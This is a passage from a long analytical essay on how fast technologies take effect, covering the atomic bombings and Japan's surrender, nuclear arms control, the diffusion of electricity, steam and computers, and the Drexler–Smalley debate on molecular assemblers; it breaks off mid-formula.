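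The atomic bomb differed from the fire raid in how likely it was to kill the people beneath it. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, estimated what the Hiroshima bomb would have done to Tokyo by applying the death rates recorded at each distance in Hiroshima to a map of Tokyo's population density. The bomb would have killed between 213,000 and 344,000 people over the centre of the fire raid, and between 267,000 and 381,000 one kilometre to the north-west. These figures are probably too high, because the map dates from 1940, when Tokyo had about 7 million inhabitants. By Wellerstein's own figure, about 5 million remained by the time of the raid. If the population had thinned out evenly, the range across both locations would be roughly 150,000 to 270,000, which is still more than the actual raid killed.

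Part of the reason was that people had less warning. A raid by hundreds of bombers takes hours, and people can hear it coming. The three aircraft that approached Hiroshima looked like a weather flight, and the authorities there had sounded an alert and then given the all-clear.

Japanese civilians had been learning how to survive fire raids. The authorities cleared firebreaks, which failed to stop the flames but gave people a way out, and about 8.5 million people left the cities. When bombers destroyed 47% of Yokohama in less than an hour, fewer than 5,000 people died. Civilians could not prepare in this way for the atomic bomb, because they did not know it existed, but preparation would have helped. In Nagasaki, about 400 people were in tunnel shelters, some almost directly below the explosion, and nearly all of those away from the entrances survived. The tunnels had room for roughly 100,000,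 but the warning system failed, and the city had had only three days to learn from Hiroshima.

The effect on production was smaller. Trains ran through Hiroshima again two days after the bomb. The large factories on the edge of the city, which produced 74% of its industrial output, were almost undamaged, and the Survey thought they could have been working almost normally within a month.

### Whether the bomb ended the war

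On 26 July the Allies had demanded Japan's surrender in the Potsdam Declaration. Japan's leaders hoped that the Soviet Union, still neutral, would help them negotiate better terms. The first bomb fell on 6 August, the Soviet Union attacked in the early hours of 9 August, and the second bomb fell later that morning. That night Emperor Hirohito sided with the ministers who wanted to accept the declaration on the one condition that he kept his position. Japan publicly announced its surrender on 15 August.

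For twenty years after the war, few American historians doubted that the bomb had made Japan surrender. Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues that the Soviet attack counted for more. Japan's Supreme War Council, the six men who ran the war, did not meet for three days after Hiroshima. On 7 August the foreign minister, Shigenori Togo, sent an urgent telegram to Moscow asking for an answer about mediation, so the bomb had not changed his policy. According to the prime minister's biography, he finally made up his mind to end the war when he heard of the Soviet invasion. American leaders had expected Soviet entry to have such an effect. *Learning from Truman's Decision* records that General George Marshall told the president it might be "the decisive action levering them into capitulation".

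Much of the dispute is about what Hirohito meant on 8 August, when he told Togo that such a weapon made it less and less possible to carry on and that he wanted the war over soon. The historian Sadao Asada takes this as a decision to accept the Allied terms. Hasegawa replies that Japan was then bargaining only with the Soviet government. The emperor's official annals, published in 2014, strengthen that reply because they put the meeting at 4.40 in the afternoon, not in the morning as historians had thought. Chijiwa points out that Tokyo had learned at noon that the Soviet foreign minister would see Japan's ambassador that night. Hirohito may therefore have been asking for faster mediation.

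In *Racing the Enemy Roundtable, Frank on Hasegawa*, a reply to Hasegawa's book on the subject, Frank grants that the Soviet attack mattered more to the politicians who wanted peace. But the army had more power than they did, and a surrender needed its obedience as well as the emperor's decision. The army planned to inflict such heavy losses on an American invasion that Washington would offer better terms. The Soviet Union had 1.6 million men in the region but very few ships to carry them to Japan, and the army's chief of staff told the emperor that Soviet entry into the war did not defeat the plan. His deputy responded to the attack by proposing martial law and more fighting.

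Atomic bombs threatened the plan in another way, because the Americans might no longer need to invade. At first, officers argued that the enemy could not have many bombs. On the morning of 9 August the war minister, Korechika Anami, still said that Japan should not assume further attacks. That afternoon, after the news from Nagasaki, he told the cabinet that the United States might have over a hundred bombs and that Tokyo could be next. His change of mind is hard to explain without the second bomb, although Hasegawa thinks that bomb had little effect.

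The leaders' own explanations don't settle the dispute. Hirohito's broadcast to the people mentioned only the new bomb, whereas a later message to the troops mentioned the Soviet invasion, according to the Nuclear Museum. Wilson (2007) concludes in *The Winning Weapon?* that Hiroshima played "virtually no role" and that the leaders blamed the bomb to save face. Losing to science was less embarrassing than losing to bad strategy, and one of the emperor's closest advisers said as much after the war. This is a reason to distrust what the leaders said about the bomb, but it doesn't show that the bomb had no effect.

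A third answer is that neither event was necessary. The Survey believed that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, without the bombs, the Soviet attack or an invasion. Frank and Hasegawa both reject this as unsupported by the Survey's own evidence, and the air force stood to benefit from a finding that ordinary bombing had been enough. Frank does think it might have happened through a new American plan of 11 August to bomb Japan's railways, which could have starved millions in a country already short of food.

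Chijiwa finds the Soviet explanation more convincing but says a single cause is extremely difficult to establish. That seems fair, since the shocks came within three days of each other and affected different people. Even Hasegawa accepts that Hiroshima made the emperor and the prime minister more anxious to end the war. The bomb influenced a handful of powerful men within days, but its effect on the decision to surrender also depended on failed hopes for diplomacy, the army's plans and the starvation of the population. The explosion was unmistakable to the bomb's builders, but in Tokyo it took two days to confirm that the bomb was atomic, and the army at first played it down.

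### Rules that came afterwards

The American government began to make permanent rules for atomic energy a year after the bombings, when Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. The act transferred the project from the army to a civilian commission, kept fissile material under a government monopoly, and made information about weapon design secret from the moment anyone thought of it. It also stopped most sharing with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

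An attempt at international control failed in the same year. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous step in atomic energy, starting with the mines. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs destroyed first and the controls agreed afterwards. Each side was asking the other to trust it until both steps were complete. The Security Council never adopted the plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

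Deterrence, the prevention of an attack by the threat of retaliation, took its place. For this to be stable, each side must have enough weapons left after a surprise attack to do unacceptable damage in return, so that neither gains by striking first. Early bombers did not meet this condition, since a surprise attack might have destroyed them on their open airfields. Missiles in hidden submarines did, but the first American submarine to carry them did not go on patrol until 1960. So for at least a decade, two hostile states had nuclear weapons without the stable deterrence that later writers credit with keeping the peace.

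The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear states promised to negotiate towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy had feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries would have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 only nine did. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

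Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki, and many scholars think a norm against use has developed alongside deterrence. In 1955 President Eisenhower could still say that he saw no reason not to use these weapons "just exactly as you would use a bullet". Such talk became unacceptable over the following decades, and the United States fought a long and unsuccessful war in Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, against an opponent that had none. It is hard to agree with Sterling that the bomb blended in with other tools, because states learned to live with it largely by refusing to treat it as an ordinary tool.

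The treaties that limited the largest nuclear arsenals took decades to negotiate, and they have been disappearing. The world's stock of warheads fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had already suspended its part in the treaty in 2023, and the terms did not allow another extension. China never accepted limits of this kind, and it nearly doubled its arsenal in the five years to 2025.

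### The same physics in a power station

Civilian nuclear power used the same discovery but developed much more slowly. The first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, but none supplied electricity to a public grid until a small Soviet plant opened at Obninsk in 1954. That year Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, suggested that people's children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". In the early 1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency projected between 3,600 and 5,000 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. The actual figure was about 350, less than a tenth of the lower estimate.

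Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity peaked at about 17.5% in 1996 and had fallen to about 9% by 2024. France still got about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power that year. In the United States, nuclear power declined because construction costs rose, demand for electricity grew more slowly after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl alarmed voters and regulators. Aschenbrenner blames environmentalists for the American decline, which is too simple an explanation.

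A nuclear power station has to compete with coal and gas on price, find a site, pass inspections and run for decades before it repays its builders. The bomb's buyer wanted two bombs to use in the summer of 1945 and was ready to pay almost anything for them. The physics was the same, so the bomb must have taken effect faster mainly because its buyer and its use were different. This is the best evidence in nuclear history for expecting a technology to take effect suddenly in one use and slowly in another.

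### How much the bomb changed politics

Within months of Hiroshima, the strategist Bernard Brodie thought the bomb had changed the purpose of armies. Until then, he wrote in *The Absolute Weapon* (1946), the main job of the military had been to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them". He thought it hardly mattered who had more bombs, so long as the country attacked could retaliate.

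Robert Jervis, a political scientist, developed the idea in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Before nuclear weapons, a state generally had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Once both sides can retaliate, the loser of the fighting can still destroy the winner, so military superiority no longer brings safety. Jervis expected this to bring peace between the great powers, few serious crises, and a strong advantage for whichever side was defending the status quo. He also complained that, decades into the nuclear age, American planners were still preparing to win a nuclear war as if nothing had changed.

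The political scientist John Mueller disagreed. In *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) he argued that the great powers would probably have stayed at peace even without nuclear weapons. They remembered two world wars, the winners of the second were fairly content with what they had, and any war between them could have grown into another world war. He compared nuclear war to a jump from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to a jump from the fifth floor. The higher jump is more frightening, but anyone who wants to live will avoid both.

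Jervis answered that governments had often gone to war believing they would win with few losses, and that nuclear weapons make this much harder to believe. His argument is stronger than Mueller's here, because memories of the First World War did not prevent the Second. But Mueller's objection is a useful caution against crediting the bomb with everything that followed 1945, and we can't test it because there was no Cold War without nuclear weapons for comparison.

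### Near misses and the record of survival

The absence of a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its captain apparently considered firing a nuclear torpedo, and by most accounts a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. In November 1979, a training exercise got into the live American warning system, which then showed a massive Soviet attack. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

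Suppose that the chance of nuclear war has been the same every year, p, since the Soviet Union's first test in 1949. The chance of getting through the 77 years to 2026 without one is

(1 − p)^77.

If the annual risk p is 0.1%, the chance of surviving for 77 years is 93%. If p is 1%, the chance is 46%. Surviving that long is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, so the record is weak evidence for the lower risk over the higher. It is strong evidence only against much larger risks, such as 3.8% a year, at which the chance of surviving this long would have been 5%.

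The real risk must have varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in most years. Near misses add some information to the bare record, though people interpret them differently. Optimists point out that a person or a second sensor caught the mistake every time, so the system had more than one layer of protection. That is a reasonable reading of 1979, when officers compared the alarm with other radar and satellite data and found no attack. It is less reassuring for 1962 and 1983, when much depended on who happened to be on duty. The difference between the two estimates grows with time. Over the next hundred years, a yearly risk of 0.1% would mean about a 10% chance of nuclear war, and a yearly risk of 1% about a 63% chance.

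## How electricity, steam and computers spread through the economy

Most technologies reach the economy as nuclear power stations did, through many separate buyers who each decide when the new thing is worth more than what they already own. The share of buyers who have switched usually traces an S over time. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again while the last few hold out. Economists often describe this with the logistic curve,

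s(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

where s is the share of possible users who have adopted by year t, t0 is the year in which the share reaches one half, and r sets the speed. The curve follows from a simple assumption, that people take up a technology after seeing others use it. The share then grows each year by r × s × (1 − s). At 1% there is hardly anyone to copy, at 99% there is hardly anyone left to persuade, and growth is fastest at 50%.

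The time from 10% to 90% depends only on r. On this curve the ratio of users to non-users, s / (1 − s), equals exp(r(t − t0)). At 10% the ratio is 1 to 9 and at 90% it is 9 to 1, so it has to grow 81-fold, which takes

ln(81) / r = 4.39 / r years.

With r = 0.15 that is about 29 years, and with r = 0.6 about 7 years. Some technologies have spread faster. In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches fitted the curve to the spread of hybrid maize and found that Iowa farmers, who only had to buy different seed, went from 10% to 90% adoption in about four years.

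The curve is more useful for describing the past than for forecasting. Its early years look almost the same as exponential growth, so they can't show where growth will stop. In the formula above, everyone eventually adopts the technology, but nuclear power levelled off at a modest share of the world's electricity, and nobody could have worked out that ceiling from its rapid growth in the early 1970s.

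### From one shaft to many motors

American factories took about thirty years to go from 10% to 90% electric. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, made them the standard example of slow diffusion. He imagined an observer in 1900 complaining that dynamos, or electrical generators, were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thomas Edison's first central power stations were nearly twenty years old by then, but only 3% of American homes had electric light, and steam still drove most factory machines.

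*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory system that the engineers had to change. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from these shafts to shorter ones, and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The whole system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop an entire room or factory. Between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power went into turning the shafts. Fire could spread through the holes in the floors that the belts passed through.

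The first factories to electrify, in the 1880s and 1890s, replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At Taftville in Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

The next step was group drive, in which each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, had 43 such motors, which turned a total of more than 5,000 feet of shafting. A foreman could stop one department without stopping the rest, and a typical factory burned 20% to 25% less coal. But energy for the machines was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

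The large gains came with unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor. A factory might need five to seven times the motor capacity that group drive required, because every motor had to be strong enough for its machine's heaviest load. But without shafts, owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, hang travelling cranes from the clear ceiling, and move a machine without disturbing its neighbours. F. B. Crocker, a professor of electrical engineering, collected manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20% or 30% with the same workers, machines and floor space. The head of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed the motors even if they had used several times as much power as the belts.

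Getting the best results from electricity required a different kind of building. Steam-powered factories often had several storeys, with walls and roofs strong enough to carry the shafting. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, described the light, single-storey factories that replaced them, where materials moved from one end to the other without doubling back.

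| Year | Electric share of the power capacity driving factory machines |
|---|---|
| 1889 | Well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | Just under 5% |
| 1904 | 11% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | Just over 50% |
| 1929 | 78% |

A logistic curve through the 1899 and 1929 figures has a growth rate r of about 0.14, which means the share takes 31 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The fit is rough, since the curve gives 18% for 1909 and the real share was 25%.

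Engineers were discussing the advantages of unit drive before 1900, so ignorance does not explain the delay. An owner with a sound steam-powered factory had no reason to knock it down, and new layouts therefore spread only as fast as firms put up new buildings. Power was also expensive at first. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reported that the real price of power fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the following decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. Architects and electrical engineers also had to learn how to design the new factories, one site at a time. Some firms never switched. According to Devine, a shoe factory in Maine was still running its machines from a line shaft in 1962.

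### The productivity gains of the 1920s

When the gains came, they were large. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, had grown by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

Output per unit of capital in manufacturing fell by half from 1879 to 1919, partly because factories were adding electric motors to machinery they already had. Over the next ten years it rose by 52%, while total output grew by 64% and hours worked fell by 5%.

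Arithmetic gives a reason to expect the gains around the middle of the S-curve. If the new kind of factory has costs 30% below the old kind and accounts for a share s of output, the industry's average cost is 1 − 0.3s, taking the old cost as 1. When s follows a logistic curve, average cost falls fastest, in percentage terms, at an s of about 54%. Electrification in American factories passed 50% in about 1919. David gave a general version of this argument, but he also warned against reading too much into such coincidences.

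Electricity caused only part of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright compared industries and found that productivity accelerated more in those that installed more individual motors. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) used their estimate to attribute about 2.4 percentage points of yearly productivity growth in manufacturing, or half of the acceleration, to these motors. This estimate may be too high, since industries that were buying motors were probably modernising in other ways.

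Much of the rest may have come from the labour market. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than ten years earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to use labour better, and cheap electricity gave them a way to do it. Ford was also showing other manufacturers how its assembly line worked. Without these conditions, electric motors might have taken longer to raise productivity.

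### Steam, and the missing computers

Steam took even longer than electricity. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but steam did not match water as a source of power in Britain until 1830. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) puts Britain's total steam power at 35,000 horsepower in 1800, 160,000 in 1830 and more than 2 million in 1870. A horsepower of steam cost a textile mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Water was cheaper for many users until engineers learned to build boilers that could safely hold high pressure. By 1870, the cost of steam had fallen to £8.

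Nicholas Crafts, a British economic historian, estimated how much steam, electricity and computers each added to growth. The main part of his calculation multiplies the growth rate of a type of equipment by the share of national income that its owners receive from it. Between 1850 and 1870, for example, steam horsepower per worker grew by 5.2% a year, but owners of steam engines received 1.2% of national income from them, so the extra horsepower added about 0.06 percentage points to annual growth. He also added the savings from better and cheaper equipment. The steam figures include railways, and the computer figures include software and communications equipment.

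| Technology and country | Period | Added to yearly growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.38 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.21 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1929 | 0.56 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.98 |
| Computers, United States | 1974–1990 | 0.69 |
| | 1991–1995 | 0.79 |
| | 1996–2000 | 1.86 |

Steam made its largest contribution about eighty years after Watt's patent, and electricity about forty years after the first power stations. These lags depend on the starting date. Steam's lag is about 140 years if counted from 1712, when Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine.

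The figures for computers are surprising because economists in the 1980s thought computers were adding almost nothing to productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American productivity growth had slowed sharply since the early 1970s, even as businesses were spending heavily on computers. This became known as the productivity paradox.

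Some economists questioned whether computers were everywhere. The first explanation in Triplett's *The Solow Productivity Paradox* (1998) is that computers were still a small share of the country's capital. David's figures support this. Computers provided about 0.6% of the services of American business equipment in 1979 and 13.8% in 1990, so when Solow wrote, computers had spread about as far through the economy as electricity had through factories at the start of the twentieth century. Computers may also have brought benefits that statisticians missed, such as letting people book a flight at any hour.

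Crafts estimated that computers were already adding more to growth before 1990 than steam ever had, and thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. The comparison with electricity is less certain. American statisticians adjust the price of computers for improvements in quality, which makes investment in them look larger, and nobody has done this for steam engines or electric motors. Crafts thought a rough correction would lower the computer figures by a little under 0.2 points, leaving the 1974–1990 figure close to electricity's 0.56. The steam figures also leave out gains that steam may have made possible in other industries.

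American productivity growth picked up after 1995, much as David had hoped. The boom faded after about 2004, making it shorter than the rise that followed electrification.

### The productivity J-curve

If firms have to reorganise before they benefit from a technology, productivity may appear to fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out this idea in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Complementary investment, such as redesigning jobs and retraining staff, brings benefits for years, as a new building does, but accountants mostly treat it as an everyday expense. The statistics therefore include the hours spent on it but not the lasting asset this work creates. Later, the new way of working increases output without any recorded investment to explain the gain, and productivity seems to jump. On a graph, the dip and the rise look like a J.

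In a simplified version that keeps labour and ordinary capital constant, the relation is

measured productivity growth = true productivity growth + c × gU − n × (gN − gY)

where Y is measured output, N is this year's unmeasured investment, U is the stock that such investment has built up, and gY, gN and gU are their yearly growth rates. The share of N in total output (Y plus N) is n, and c is the percentage by which total output rises when U rises by 1%. When N grows faster than Y, measured productivity is too low. When N shrinks and U is large, it is too high.

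A hypothetical firm can produce 100 units of goods a year. For three years it diverts work worth 5 units a year to reorganising itself. Each year of reorganising permanently raises what it can produce by 1 unit, starting the year after.

| Year | Total output | Reorganisation | Measured output | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 95 | −5.0% |
| 2 | 101 | 5 | 96 | +1.1% |
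| 3 | 102 | 5 | 97 | +1.0% |
| 4 | 103 | 0 | 103 | +6.2% |
| 5 | 103 | 0 | 103 | 0 |

The official figures show a slump in year 1 and a boom in year 4. In the formula, the year 4 boom consists of 1.0% from the larger stock of reorganised work and 5.2% from the end of the reorganising. True productivity growth is zero throughout, because the extra 3 units are the return on an investment of 15.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above the official level if it included the unmeasured investment that went with computers and software. They inferred this investment from share prices. If investors value a firm at far more than its visible assets, the difference may be the value of its reorganised work, but it may also be the value of a monopoly or a mistake by the investors.

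The J-curve is also a convenient excuse for anyone whose technology isn't working, because spending on a useless reorganisation produces the same initial dip in productivity as spending on a useful one. Observers can tell the two apart only by whether productivity later rises. David was optimistic about computers, but he warned that firms in such a transition spend heavily on approaches that fail.

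### Shorter waits

The wait was eighty years for steam and forty for electricity, which suggests that it is getting shorter. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), by Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, found the same trend across 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later that a technology was invented, a trend that began long before computers.

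The lag between a technology's invention and its adoption can't keep shrinking at a constant rate. At 4.3 years a decade, a lag of 45 years would reach zero in about a century, and countries can't adopt a technology before it is invented. The trend may also look steeper than it is. Comin and Hobijn's data end in 2003, so a technology invented in 1980 could not show a lag of more than 23 years, and technologies that were still spreading slowly are missing.

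Their lag is the time until a technology arrives in a country, and most people there may not use it until much later. Comin later found with Martí Mestieri that the gap between rich and poor countries had narrowed in how soon they got new technologies but widened in how much they used them.

Spread within a country has also become faster in some cases. According to Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, electricity reached American farms more than thirty years after it reached cities, and the personal computer reached most homes twenty years after its first mass-market model. Generative AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five. One reason they give is that AI runs on equipment people already have. Electricity companies had to run a wire to every farm, whereas internet companies had already built most of what a chatbot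 needs to reach its users. But firms have not already reorganised themselves for AI, and reorganisation was the slow part of electrification.

### Diffusion and national power

If most of the benefit comes from widespread use, the country that invents a technology may gain less than the one that uses it best. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, makes this argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks a country gains a longer-lasting advantage by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and that this depends more on having many competent engineers than on having a few brilliant scientists. Many other scholars have thought that a country rises by dominating the newest industries and profiting while it has few rivals.

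His case from the late nineteenth century compares the United States with Germany and Britain. German firms led the world in synthetic dyes and other science-based industries. American firms were better at using machine tools and interchangeable parts to make products from sewing machines to bicycles, and American colleges trained many practical mechanical engineers. The United States, not Germany, overtook Britain as the leading economy. A century later, Japanese firms dominated memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan fell back.

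Both cases fit Ding's theory, but they also fit other explanations. The United States had a huge home market and abundant coal, iron and oil. Japan suffered a collapse in property prices and a banking crisis in the 1990s. These causes are hard to separate with only three industrial revolutions to study. The argument is more convincing as a warning that leadership in invention is not enough, since one clear counterexample can show that.

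Ding and Allan Dafoe extended the argument to war in *Engines of Power* (2023). They held that studies of military technology concentrate too much on particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs and aircraft carriers. A general-purpose technology affects armed forces broadly and after a long delay, and much of its effect comes through the productivity of the industries that supply them. Electricity was their main example. Navies had electric searchlights by the 1880s and used radio in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905, but radar, which changed both air and naval warfare, came into use only around the start of the Second World War. Countries with strong electrical industries gained the most.

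Electricity also contributed to the atomic bomb, a weapon that appeared suddenly. The plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that separated uranium for the Hiroshima bomb needed enormous amounts of power, and the army chose the site partly because there were public dams nearby. Sixty years of gradual electrification had made it possible to build those plants in about two years.

### The Industrial Revolution

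These findings suggest that general-purpose technologies take effect slowly. The Industrial Revolution was also slow, yet it changed almost everything about ordinary life in Britain. By the estimates that Crafts uses, British output grew by 1.7% a year from 1780 to 1831, of which only 0.3 points came from higher total factor productivity. From 1831 to 1873 output grew by 2.4% a year. Neither rate was explosive, but over the 93 years output grew more than sixfold. Most of the population came to live in towns, and British power reached most of the world.

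Yearly growth figures also did not capture the most important change. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, sees the essence of the Industrial Revolution as "the invention of a new method of invention" rather than fast growth in the short run. Once people had learned to look for improvements systematically, each generation could expect more of them. An IMF article (2025) describes AI in the same way. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, accepts that general-purpose technologies usually work gradually, but thinks that if AI replaced human labour in most kinds of work, the closest comparisons would be the Industrial Revolution and the beginning of farming.

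The change badly hurt some workers. In the early nineteenth century, mechanical spinning had made yarn cheap, and the people who wove it by hand were in demand. A cotton weaver could earn more than 20 shillings a week in 1805. By the early 1830s, with power looms spreading and too many people in the trade, weavers usually earned about 6 shillings. Prices had also fallen, but by much less. Britain had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers in the 1820s and fewer than 50,000 by 1850.

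Historians disagree about how much workers in general suffered. Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%. Other wage series rise faster. Crafts does not think a general-purpose technology did major harm to workers' living standards in this period. Britain's population was growing very fast, which would normally have pushed wages down. *Productivity growth in the Industrial Revolution*, a conference paper, attributes all of the extra productivity growth that prevented this to new technology. Both views could be right, since technology may have kept the average worker from getting poorer while it ruined the weavers.

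Britain coped with industry largely by building new institutions, often long after the damage had begun. Parliament's first responses included banning trade unions in 1799 and, in 1812, introducing the death penalty for destroying knitting machines. It legalised unions in 1824 and appointed the first factory inspectors in 1833. Most working men in towns could not vote until 1867.

"Absorbed" is therefore a weaker word than it first appears. Britain absorbed the power loom in the sense that it came in through markets, firms and laws and had only a small effect on national output in any one year. But a technology can be absorbed over several decades and still end a whole way of life, and change that is slow for a country can be much too fast for a person with one trade. A weaver who started work at fifteen in 1805 was 43 when the factory inspectors arrived, and they had no authority over people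 who worked at home. A royal commission on the handloom weavers finished its work in 1841, and its main advice was that they should find another occupation and keep their children out of weaving.

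## What became of nanotechnology

Forecasts about nanotechnology came before the technology itself, whereas steam engines, electric motors and computers were already working when economists began to measure how they spread. In the 1980s a few writers expected machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, and some feared that such machines might destroy life on Earth. By 2026 nobody had built these machines, but nanotechnology had become a large field of research that had produced coatings, computer chips and vaccines.

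### Drexler's assemblers

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler, in *Engines Of Creation* (1986), divided technology into two styles. Bulk technology, such as chipping flint or etching silicon, moves enormous numbers of atoms at once without controlling where each one goes. Molecular technology would put individual atoms and molecules in chosen places. Its main tool would be the assembler, a device that presses reactive molecules together at an exact spot so that they bond. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle call this process mechanosynthesis in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, their technical survey of the idea.

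Drexler's evidence that such machines could exist came from living cells. A ribosome reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the order they specify, which makes it a programmable machine for building proteins. He expected engineers to design their own proteins first, then use protein machines to build stronger machines.

One assembler would be useless for making anything large. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, so an assembler that placed a million atoms a second would take 1.6 billion years to build one gram. Molecular manufacturing therefore needs a vast number of assemblers working at once, and the obvious way to get them is to have assemblers build more assemblers. Drexler imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. If every copy did the same, there would be 69 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours.

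This led to the fear known as "grey goo". In 1986 Drexler warned that artificial bacteria might spread on the wind and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". Doubling alone doesn't make this likely. If nothing stopped it, a bacterium weighing a trillionth of a gram and dividing every 20 minutes would have descendants weighing about as much as the Earth in 44 hours, but bacteria run out of food and other organisms eat them. The danger depended on replicators that were tougher than bacteria, could live on almost anything and had no predators, and nobody knew whether engineers could make them.

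Drexler later thought the fear of runaway replicators had done more harm than good. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators, because a fixed factory would be simpler and more efficient. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, complained that the topic had distracted people from serious issues such as competition between countries. He still considered runaway replicators physically possible. The proposed factories could build more factories, so production could still grow exponentially, but only if somebody ran them and supplied materials.

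### The exchange with Smalley

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, hollow molecules of carbon. Smalley had entered nanotechnology after reading Drexler's book, but in 2001 he argued in *Scientific American* that assemblers were impossible. The two men then exchanged four letters, which *Chemical & Engineering News* published with an introduction by Baum (2003) as *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

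Smalley originally objected that an assembler would need several manipulators, or "fingers", to control the atoms that move during a chemical reaction. Because the fingers would also be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they held would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. An assembler would hold a whole molecule, whose bonds would keep its atoms together. Smalley took this as a concession and said that larger building blocks would need even more fingers, but he didn't explain why a molecule that holds itself together would need them.

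Drexler had compared assemblers to enzymes and ribosomes, so Smalley asked what kind of chemistry the assemblers would use. He wrote that enzymes work only in water, and that water-based machinery can't make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon. Machinery that worked without water would need a chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". He also asked how an assembler would detect a damaged enzyme or correct a mistake.

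Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors would bring the molecules together, computers would control them, and spare parts would take over when others failed. He added that chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond by ordinary reactions. Smalley had overstated his case, since chemists in the 1980s had found that some enzymes work in organic solvents with very little water. But Drexler mostly described how factories work in general, and he did not name the molecules that would do the work in his.

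Smalley's strongest argument was that if a robot arm pushes two molecules together, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. An enzyme surrounds the molecules with many carefully placed atoms that guide the reaction, and a simple arm has nothing like this. Drexler answered that an arm prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the molecules away from everything else, and that designers could avoid any reaction that still went wrong.

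A standard approximation in chemistry shows what this requires. If two reactions compete under the same conditions and differ mainly in the energy needed to start them, the wrong one happens less often than the right one by a factor of about

exp(−ΔE / kT)

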